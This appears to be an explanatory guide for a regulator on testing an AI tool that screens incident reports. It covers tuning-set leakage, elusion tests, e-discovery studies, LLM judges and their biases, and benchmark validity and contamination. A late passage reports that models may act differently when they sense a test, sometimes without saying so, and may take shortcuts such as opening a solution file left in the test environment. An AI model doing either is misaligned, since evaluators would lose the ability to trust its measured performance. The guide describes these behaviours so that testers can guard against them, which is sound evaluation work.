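Developers improve a prompt by trying it on labelled reports, looking at the mistakes and rewording it. They can't also use those reports for the final estimate of how well the prompt performs. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true recall of 85%, on the same 138 serious reports. If the prompts miss different reports, the best of them will score about 90% by luck alone. The team would choose that prompt, but its recall on new reports would still be about 85%.

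The regulator should set the test reports aside before anyone writes a prompt, and give them to somebody outside the development team. It should divide the reports by incident, so that one account of a crane collapse can't end up in the tuning set and another in the test set. Test reports must also stay out of the prompt's worked examples and the documents that the tool retrieves. If developers study the misses after a failed test and revise the prompt, those reports become tuning data and the next test needs new ones. Even with new reports, repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate tool will pass by chance. If a tool whose recall is just below 85% has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

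The supplier of the underlying model can unknowingly cause the same problem, because the model may have been trained on published test questions and their answers. O'Brien recommends that evaluators write their own test items. For the same reason, NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Unpublished incident reports are less likely to have been in the training data, but news coverage of the worst accidents may have been. The team can check whether recall is lower for incidents that the news did not cover.

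### The elusion test

Once assessors have read every flagged report, the regulator knows that the tool has found 1,800 serious ones, but not how many remain among the 97,400 unflagged reports. An elusion test estimates that number from a random sample of the unflagged reports. Elusion is the share of unflagged reports that the tool should have flagged. Its true value here is 200 ÷ 97,400, or about 0.2%.

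If assessors read 1,500 unflagged reports and find three serious ones, estimated elusion is 0.2%. That implies about 195 missed reports among all 97,400 unflagged ones, and a recall of 1,800 ÷ 1,995, or 90%. But an estimate based on only three reports is very imprecise. A count of three is consistent with an average of 0.6 to 8.8 serious reports per sample of this size. This corresponds to between 40 and 569 missed reports overall, which gives a 95% interval for recall of roughly 76% to 98%. The tool would fail the 85% criterion because the interval extends below 85%, even though the estimate is above it.

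Finding 20 serious reports in 10,000 gives the same estimate but narrows the interval to about 86% to 94%, which passes. Reading the 10,000 reports would take 1,000 hours. A random sample of 10,000 from all the reports, flagged and unflagged, would give an interval of about 85% to 94%, so the elusion test saves little work. In both cases the precision depends mostly on the number of misses in the sample, which would be about 20.

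The regulator can reduce its reading further by sampling a larger share of the reports that the tool almost flagged. Suppose the 7,400 unflagged reports with the highest scores contain 150 of the 200 misses. A weighted estimate from a sample of 500 of those reports and 1,000 of the other 90,000 would be about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 2,900.

Elusion can be low even when a tool misses many serious reports. If a supplier reads 300 unflagged reports and finds nothing serious, elusion could still be 1%. In 97,400 reports that would be 974 misses, and recall would be only 65%. A tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion of just 2%. The buyer should always ask for the implied recall and its interval.

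### The dispute over elusion in legal review

Lawyers who search large collections for a lawsuit often use technology-assisted review. Software ranks the documents, lawyers label those at the top, and the software learns from their labels and reranks the rest. The lawyers stop when few relevant documents turn up, and commonly check the result with an elusion test on the documents nobody has read. This check assumes that the lawyers correctly labelled the documents they did read.

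ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, uses an invented case to show how much that assumption can matter. Forrest works for an e-discovery firm and advises plaintiffs, who usually want the other side to produce more documents.

| | Labelled relevant | Labelled not relevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
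| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion sample alone gives an estimated recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. A stratified test, which samples all three groups, gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Most of the drop comes from Forrest's assumption that the lawyers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected. If they had been wrong about 2%, recall would have been 70%, and the elusion sample alone would have overstated it only slightly.

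*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports results from a real case. The administrators of a collapsed Irish insurer had more than 300 million documents and paid experienced barristers to review some of them with two competing tools. For six categories of document, the researchers measured one commercial tool's recall with an elusion test and with what they call a confusion-matrix test, which also sampled documents the barristers had already labelled. They ran each elusion test twice, once with the original reviewers and once with new ones.

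| Category | Elusion, original reviewers | Elusion, new reviewers | Confusion-matrix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 59% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave a higher recall estimate in five of the six categories, sometimes by more than 20 points. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to reviewers applying a stricter standard of relevance because they know that every relevant document they find in an elusion sample will lower the reported recall. In a seventh category, which had an ambiguous definition, the two elusion tests estimated recall at 98% and 100%, because reviewers could justify rejecting almost any document.

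That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. New reviewers had less reason to protect the original result, yet they produced a higher recall than the original reviewers in three categories. The two methods also measured slightly different things, because the confusion-matrix test counted relevant documents that only the rival tool, developed by Grossman and Cormack, had found. Austin (2024) reports in *Three New TAR Articles from Grossman, Cormack & Grant Thornton Ireland* that a related study of the same litigation concluded that their tool beat the commercial one on every measure.

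The case for sampling every group is still strong, and US courts have ordered it in at least two large lawsuits. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, also recommends a version of it, a single sample across the full collection, when a review combines several methods. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), adds that the people who judge the sample should be independent and should not know how the review treated each document.

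The regulator can follow this advice with little extra work by mixing unflagged reports with flagged ones that assessors accepted or dismissed, removing any sign of which is which, and having other assessors read them all. If 5% of the 800 dismissed reports turn out to be serious, assessors wrongly dismissed 40 serious reports that the tool had flagged. The tool's recall would then be about 90%, but the recall of the tool and assessors together would be about 88%, and an elusion test alone can't distinguish the two.

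Harbison and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody should use recall as an absolute standard for accepting a review because reviewers disagree so much about relevance. This objection is strong where the parties have defined relevance loosely, but weaker for the regulator, which can write its own definition of "serious" and measure how consistently assessors apply it.

### Studies of generative AI review in 2026

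Lawyers have begun to replace the ranking software with language models that classify each document from a written prompt. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a past case, with help from an e-discovery vendor. The tool had 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision against human reviewers' labels. An earlier draft gave 89% and 85%.

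Keeling and Mangum also worked on a larger comparison, which the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. It used 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. A subject expert labelled a random 1,000 of them and found 73 relevant. Measured against those labels, aiR had a recall of 87.7%, while a review that used Relativity's older ranking software and contract lawyers had 64.4%. An elusion test had put the older review's recall at 100%. Both figures for the older review can be right, because the elusion test found no relevant documents in a sample of those the software had discarded, while the contract lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents the expert considered relevant.

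Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the headline comparison was unfair. In the older review, a document counted as found only if the contract lawyers agreed that it was relevant, but the language model's choices were not checked this way. Applying the same rule to both tools reverses the result.

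| | aiR | Older ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's comparison | 88%, without lawyers' check | 64%, with lawyers' check |
| Both with the lawyers' check | 60% | 64% |
| Both without the lawyers' check | 88% | 97% |

Using the older software in the way that produced the 97% would probably have taken too much review time, so that result doesn't make it the better choice. Cormack and Grossman's preferred alternative, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, performed about as well as aiR. They kept the expert's 1,000 documents out of its training data, as a fair test requires, but the method is their own, so they have an interest in the result too.

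The sample also limits what either side can conclude. Recall depends on only the 73 relevant documents in the sample of a thousand, so the intervals are wide, from 52% to 75% for the older review and from 78% to 94% for aiR. The study covered one case and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Cormack and Grossman note that the opioid lawsuits received so much publicity that the results may not carry over to an obscure dispute. The studies show that a language model can do this work well, but not that it is generally better than the older methods.

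### The reports tested and the reports to come

A recall of 90% on 138 serious reports can describe only those reports, or it can be an estimate for all similar reports, including next year's. NIST's guide AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of items and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential items like them. A buyer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because another random set of items might have been easier or harder.

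Running the same test several times helps more when a tool's misses change from run to run. Both tools in the earlier example have 90% recall, but the first has stable misses and the second has misses that vary. A single run on 138 serious reports gives a margin of about 5 points for each tool's generalized recall. Five runs on the same reports reduce the second tool's margin to about 2 points but leave the first tool's at 5. Only more reports can narrow the first tool's margin.

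Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have long used. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so it can estimate performance on untested items.

NIST's *New Report* describes applying a method for estimating generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on new questions, to 22 language models on three public benchmarks. The estimates were similar to those from simple averages, but their intervals were narrower. The method also estimated the difficulty of each question, which can expose faulty ones. On a set of hard science questions, these estimates bore little relation to the question writers' difficulty ratings. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark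 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could not safely assume that the higher scorer would do better on new questions.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were valid. On the tables, some questions were much harder than others, and models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the arguments, their answers to the same question varied more between runs. The regulator could use the same analysis to decide whether to spend its next hundred hours labelling more reports or running the tool more often on the reports it already has.

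The narrower intervals require extra assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies across items. The regulator will probably gain most from the method when it compares several suppliers on the same reports, since it is hard to estimate each report's difficulty from one tool's yes-or-no answers. No statistical model can make up for an unrepresentative sample. If all the test reports came from building sites, the estimate would apply to similar reports from building sites, and the regulator would still have to test the tool on reports from chemical plants.

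## Scoring summaries and other free-text answers

A flag on an incident report is either right or wrong, so testers can count the errors. Suppose the regulator also has the tool write a short summary of each of the 2,600 flagged reports, to help assessors decide which to open first. Many summaries of the same report could be good, and changing one word in any of them could reverse its meaning.

### Comparing the output with a reference summary

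ROUGE and BLEU are long-established metrics that count the words or short phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The table gives the F1 scores of two summaries for the reference "The relief valve did not open and the tank burst." F1 combines precision and recall, which are calculated here for words instead of documents.

| Summary | Words shared with the reference | F1 | Correct? |
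|---|---|---|---|
| "The relief valve did open and the tank burst." | 9 of 9 | 0.95 | No |
| "Pressure ruptured the vessel because its safety valve stayed shut." | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | Yes |

The summary with the higher score could send an inspector to look for a weak tank instead of a stuck valve.

Embedding metrics such as BERTScore convert each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context, then match it with the most similar word in the other text. The correct summary would get credit because "ruptured" is close to "burst". But the wrong summary has a near-perfect match for every word and lacks only "not", so it would probably still score higher.

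These metrics carry some information. *Clinical Text Summarization* compared several of them with physicians' preferences and found that BERTScore tracked correctness better than BLEU or ROUGE. BLEU tracked completeness best, perhaps only because a longer text has more words that can match. With little effort, a team can use a metric like this to detect that a new prompt has changed the summaries a great deal, but not to show that the summaries are safe.

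### The options in the draft standard

The draft standard ISO/IEC 23282 covers methods for measuring the quality of an NLP system's results and, according to ISO (2026), gives guidance on choosing and interpreting them. It matches automatic metrics to types of task.

| Type of task | Example at the regulator | Some of the metrics in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Flagging serious reports | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
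| Ranking | Ordering the queue | Precision and recall among the top documents |
| Generating text | Summarising a report | BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore |

The draft also covers human rating protocols. Of the four with their own headings, three come from testing speech and sound. The fourth, the mean opinion score, is an average of individual ratings. It suits written text but can hide a serious error. If nine readers rate the valve summary 5 out of 5 for clarity and the tenth notices the missing "not" and gives it 1, the average is still 4.6. A separate part of the draft sets out criteria for quality and for errors. Error categories are more useful for high-stakes work because a reader can act on them. The contents list from DIN (2026), the German standards institute, has a heading for "learned metrics" but none for language models as judges.

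The standard was still a committee draft in December 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2025). DIN published the next draft for public comment on 4 September 2026, and the comment period closed on 4 November, so the text may still change.

### Scoring claim by claim

Claim-level scoring doesn't need a reference summary, because reviewers compare the output with the source document. Suppose an incident report contains this passage: "During a pressure test, the relief valve on tank 4 did not open. The tank burst and cut a worker's arm. The same valve had stuck in March." The tool's summary contains four claims: the valve opened during the test, the tank burst, a worker's arm was cut, and the company has replaced the valve.

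Reviewers first split the summary into separate claims and check each one against the report.

| Claim in the summary | What the report says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The valve opened during the test | It did not open | Contradicted, major |
| The tank burst | The same | Supported |
| The burst cut a worker's arm | The same | Supported |
| The company has replaced the valve | Nothing | Unsupported, major |

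This check can't reveal what the summary leaves out, so reviewers also list the facts in the report that an assessor would need and look for each one in the summary. Here they would find that the March failure is missing. This omission is also a major error, because a valve that sticks repeatedly suggests poor maintenance.

Unsupported claims and omissions need separate error rates, because a tool that summarized every report as "An incident occurred" would make no unsupported claims but omit nearly everything.

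Reviewers also need written rules for how to count errors and how much inference to allow. For example, the valve error could count once, as a contradicted claim, or twice, because the true fact is also missing. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a scorer who counts every claim the source does not directly support as an invention will flag legitimate medical reasoning and inflate the error rate.

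Graders also need a rule for judging severity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of only 0.18 between two language models that graded the importance of the same clinical details. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although that comparison also involved different models and details.

### A clinical study of 12,999 sentences

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used this approach on clinical notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of simulated primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Fifty doctors took part. Two reviewers checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from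 the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

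The percentages look small because they are shares of sentences, and a note has about 29 sentences. The omission rate is also a share of everything said in the consultation, including small talk that no note should contain. Asgari and colleagues stress that unsupported content was more likely to be major than omissions were, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors.

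Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation.

Changing the prompt had a large effect on the number of errors. One revision cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes, and a series of revisions to another design cut them from 61 to none. But having GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note raised major unsupported content from 4 sentences to 25.

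The study found no major omissions in 25 notes, but a sample that small is consistent with a major omission in as many as 12% of new notes. The team had also revised its prompts after seeing earlier results, which further weakens the finding. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. The study tested only one model, now old, so a buyer can learn more from the method than from the error rates.

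Other studies have found far more errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for unsupported content in medical summaries. It also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their tools on external data and only one analysed the risk to patients. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of three commercial products that write notes from consultations. The audit found at least one verified failure in 31% of 565 notes, and two of the products had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

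### How model judges work

Many teams now use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, because checking by hand takes many people. Checking 450 notes took 50 doctors. The judge's prompt usually contains the source document, the output, a criterion and the permitted answers. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compares three formats.

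| Format | Example for the regulator |
|---|---|
| Single score | "From 1 to 5, how complete is this summary?" |
| Comparison | "Which of these two summaries is more accurate?" |
| Pass or fail | "Does this summary contradict the report?" |

When a tool has to meet a pass criterion, pass-or-fail questions are the best way to score its answers. A comparison can show which of two tools is better, but both may be too poor to use.

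Pakull and colleagues tested six judges on German hospital documents and found that no prompt design improved any judge's performance in all three formats. Adding detailed rules for each criterion helped most of the judges find errors but made all six less accurate at scoring from 1 to 5. A judge that does well with one format or prompt therefore needs to be checked again before use with another.

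Judges also have biases that have nothing to do with whether an answer is right:

- **Order.** In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, judges favoured whichever answer came first, for every language and criterion. Pakull and colleagues found that swapping two summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Testers can run every comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.
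- **Length.** Compared with people, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 clearly favoured longer answers in *PRIMEAPE*, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. The team therefore has to measure this bias for the particular judge it uses.
- **Own style.** Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked the same answers, by 1.22 places on average. A scoring rubric did not remove the bias.

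Using a judge from a different developer solves only part of the last problem. In Pakull and colleagues' study, experts preferred human-written discharge summaries to model-written ones 85% of the time, but one of the better judges did so only 66% of the time. The judge most biased towards the model-written summaries was not the model that wrote them, so the judges may share a bias towards the way language models write.

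### Validating a judge against several people

People disagree with one another, so a high agreement figure does not settle whether an LLM judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that accounts for this disagreement. It needs at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 items, and it also applies to models that label documents.

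Suppose three assessors and a judge each label the same 100 summaries "acceptable" or "faulty". The tester picks one assessor, A, and compares A's labels and the judge's labels with those of the other two assessors. The judge matches the other two better on 8 summaries, A matches them better on 12, and the judge and A tie on 80. The judge is therefore at least as good as A on 88% of summaries, and A is at least as good as the judge on 92%.

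The test then subtracts an allowance from A's figure because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points for experts, so the judge's 88% has to be significantly higher than 72%, and it is. The tester repeats the comparison for the other two assessors, correcting for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the assessors.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at only 10 points for online workers and higher for experts, because experts' time costs more. That is a poor reason to accept more missed errors in a safety check. They do suggest requiring the judge to win against more people when the stakes are high.

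The basic test can also pass a useless judge when faults are rare. Suppose 5 of the 100 summaries are faulty and all three assessors catch them. A judge that labelled every summary acceptable would still pass, because it would do worse than each assessor on only five items, well within the allowance. The regulator would need the variant that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon, 2026) presents a successor that does not need the same people to label every item. The new test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. The test uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, so the judge that called everything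 acceptable would fail.

The results vary greatly by task. None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed at rating summaries with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four worked examples. Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations, which rose to 47% with each model's best prompt. On the summary ratings, replacing a person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, but nine of the eleven models tested lowered it.

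### Where judges match experts and where they fail

LLM judges work best when the categories are clear and the evidence is in the text. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93% of the time (kappa 0.85). *Artificial Authority* describes a judge whose scores for record summaries agreed closely with clinicians' scores. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians needed about 10 minutes.

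Completeness is harder. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with two eye doctors who rated answers to patients' questions.

| | Kappa, judge and senior doctor | Kappa, the two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Fox and colleagues tested judges on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was something added or altered, eight judge designs ranked the faulty note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. An omission leaves no text for the judge to examine, and for these errors the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge to look for omissions, or asking it eight times, helped only slightly.

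The remedy that worked best was to have the model list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one. Listing facts improved the checking, although it had made GPT-4's notes worse in Asgari and colleagues' study. Even so, the most sensitive version detected only 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones. Fox works for Composo, which uses model judges in its own product, so the company had no obvious interest in reporting that they miss most omissions. Physicians also did poorly in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in draft messages to patients, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

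Pakull and colleagues examined the effect of replacing a hospital's expert panel with one of the better model judges they tested. The judge's rating differed from the experts' in 57% of cases, and it picked a different winner in 42% of comparisons. It usually rated reports as more accurate and more succinct than the experts did. Another judge, which found the most errors, missed 10% of those that experts considered major or critical and raised many false alarms. The study covered only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so stronger commercial models might do better.

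There is less evidence from law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between several judges and a legal expert on explanations of court outcomes, but used only 30 documents.

### When the judge and the tool share a blind spot

Using one language model to check another is partly circular. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to GPT-written text containing errors that neither model can recognise. The regulator could have this problem even with models from different developers. If the scanner skips the page that describes an injury, neither the tool nor the judge receives that page, and the judge will find that the summary matches the incomplete text.

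The usual reply is that the judge can make mistakes as long as people measure how often it is wrong. Suppose it flags 130 of the 2,600 summaries as faulty and passes the other 2,470. Assessors who can't see these results read all 130 flagged summaries and a random 400 of those that passed.

| | Judge called faulty | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 130 | 2,470 |
| Read by assessors | 130 | 400 |
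| Faulty, according to assessors | 91 | 16 |
| Estimated faulty in the whole group | 91 | 99 |

The judge's results alone would give a fault rate of 5%. The corrected estimate is about 190 faulty summaries, or 7.3%, with a range of roughly 150 to 250 due to sampling error. The judge flagged only about half of these faulty summaries. Statisticians have developed more efficient corrections of this kind.

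This reply is right about the overall rate if the assessors' answers are sound. They need to compare each summary with the original scan, because the skipped page is missing from the extracted text and they would miss it too. But the correction, like an elusion test, leaves most of the misses unfound, here about 83 faulty summaries. If a fault in one of those could cause serious harm, the regulator can't rely on the judge to decide which summaries assessors check.

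## Deciding how much weight a benchmark score can carry

Testing the incident-report tool properly takes the regulator hundreds of hours of labelling, while a supplier can offer a benchmark score at once. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare models. Suppose the supplier's brochure reports 94% on a public benchmark of "safety reasoning", made up of multiple-choice questions from exams for safety officers. The regulator wants to know whether the tool will find at least 85% of serious reports. To infer this from the benchmark score, the regulator has to make four assumptions.

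| Assumption | How it could fail here | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The items represent the ability | Most of the questions are about regulations, and few are about judging danger | Read a random 50 items |
| The task needs that ability | An assessor has to notice danger in a vague account, with no list of answers to choose from | List what the task requires and look for it in the items |
| The benchmark's conditions match the work | Each question is a paragraph of clean text, but some reports are sixty scanned pages | Compare length, format, prompt and settings |
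| The score is not inflated | The model saw the questions during training | Try new questions of the same kind |

If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, a higher score doesn't help. A model that answers 99% of the exam questions correctly may still overlook an injury on page 40.

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability that the benchmark's makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Its aspects include content validity (whether the items cover everything important in the ability), predictive validity (whether scores forecast later performance), convergent validity (whether scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability), and discriminant validity (whether scores differ from those on tests of other abilities).

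A benchmark can measure one ability well and still be of little use to the regulator, because the tool may need a different ability. Even a benchmark on the right task can omit information the regulator needs. If the supplier's 94% were the tool's accuracy on incident reports, half of them serious and half harmless, the regulator would still not know the tool's recall or how many false alarms to expect.

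### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers build benchmarks for large language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

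| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the paper define the ability? | 78.2% do, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
| Are the tasks real? | Under 10% use complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% use only artificial ones |
| Where do the items come from? | 42.6% take at least some from earlier benchmarks, and 31.2% use some that a language model generated |
| How did the researchers choose the items? | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part |
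| Does the paper give uncertainty estimates or statistical tests? | 16.0% do |
| Does it give evidence of construct validity? | 53.4% do |
| Does it compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting? | 31.2% do |

The complete real-world tasks included writing a database query to answer a plain-English question, while the artificial tasks included reading invented conversations and answering questions about what each speaker believed. Artificial tasks can isolate an ability that real work mixes with others, but someone must then show that the ability carries over to real work. Fewer than a third of the papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

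Convenient data can also be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because calculators aren't allowed. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Safety exam questions could have a similar flaw if they describe hazards in textbook terms, since a member of the public who smells gas may never use the word "leak".

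The lack of statistical tests matters most when a supplier claims to have beaten a rival. On 500 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so a lead of one point is weak evidence that the supplier's tool is better.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks: define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim to construct validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for that subject. But the problems require reading, logic and arithmetic together, so a low score doesn't show which skill was lacking, and a high score is weaker support for a claim about logical reasoning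 in general than for one about school mathematics.

The review has weaknesses. Only 46 of the papers had two independent reviews, and agreement on these was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that treats every answer as equally likely by chance. Findings that depend on judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, are therefore probably less reliable than the count of papers with statistical tests. The team had checked GPT-4o mini's screening against human labels for just 50 papers, where its F1 was 84%, so the model may have discarded some relevant papers. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, which may include many that hospitals and law firms rely on. Finally, it counted practices without measuring how much they distort a score, so a benchmark with a poor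 definition might still predict performance at work quite well.

### Estimating the ability behind the scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, looks for a statistical way to deal with flawed benchmarks. Any single mathematics benchmark has flaws, but the separate errors of many benchmarks should partly cancel out when their scores are combined. For this purpose, psychologists use latent factor models, which assume that a few hidden abilities explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

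Latent factor models can mislead when applied to language models because larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading scores and sprint times improve together because older children are better at both, not because reading and running draw on a single ability. Kearns argues that, similarly, the "ability" a latent factor model finds in language models is often little more than their size.

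Instead of a latent factor model, computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. This approach ignores measurement error, so it fits the quirks of particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. Kearns fitted all three models to results from a public leaderboard. The combined model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that favour simplicity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

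Estimating an ability from several benchmark scores improves on treating a score and an ability as the same thing, but it only uses benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores. It does not connect the estimated ability to incident reports. Combining scores also cancels only unrelated errors. If a model's training data included the answers to all the benchmarks, every score would be too high, and so would the estimate. A regulator assessing one tool would do better to measure the tool's recall directly.

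### How scores become inflated

A model that has memorised an answer from its training data can answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Bean and colleagues say that this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They report that models' scores fell significantly on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and consider contamination the likely reason.

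A fresh set might be harder, however. One way to check is to test an older model, whose training ended before the benchmark was published, on both sets. If the older model does equally well on both and the newer one scores 94% on the published set but 81% on the fresh one, leaked answers are a much better explanation for the gap than difficulty.

A developer can also inflate a score without any leak, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Luck helps raise the best score, as it did with the best of the twenty prompts, and a reader who sees only that score can't correct for the selection. Kearns cites 2025 work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. A similar selection can happen more slowly across a whole field, as researchers keep the methods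 that raise scores on a popular benchmark. After some years, the methods suit that benchmark better than the actual work.

Keeping test items secret prevents most memorisation. But NIST's programme with secret test data started with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. At launch, it therefore offered nothing to buyers of document-screening tools.

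Faulty items usually lower a score, as they did on MedCalc-Bench, but they can distort other measures more. Princeton University researchers testing the reliability of AI agents found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Agents that were confident and right looked overconfident when they were marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. If a regulator wants a tool that passes uncertain reports to an assessor, such errors could lead it to reject a suitable one.

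As models improve, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the best models. If 10 of a benchmark's 500 items have wrong reference answers, a perfect tool would score 98%, and the difference between tools at 97% and 98% may depend mostly on which of them happens to give the same wrong answers. The corrected test of word meanings, on which the best models score about 95%, is close to saturation. Scores on a saturated benchmark can still be accurate, but buyers may read 98% as near-perfection at the job when it shows only that the questions have become easy.

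Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* treats this as a threat to external validity, the extent to which results hold outside the test. Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, but a model may also recognise a test without saying so. Measuring this unstated recognition is an open research problem, so a buyer cannot simply subtract its effect from the score. The same document warns that models may find shortcuts, such as searching for the answers online or opening a solution file left in the test environment.

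The regulator can reduce both problems in its own test. It can cut the tool's internet access where the task doesn't need it, and mix the test reports in with the day's ordinary ones, using the same format and channel. If the tool flags 2.6% of a random sample of past reports in a separate test but only 1% of similar reports that arrive as usual, the regulator should find out why.

### What benchmarks are good for

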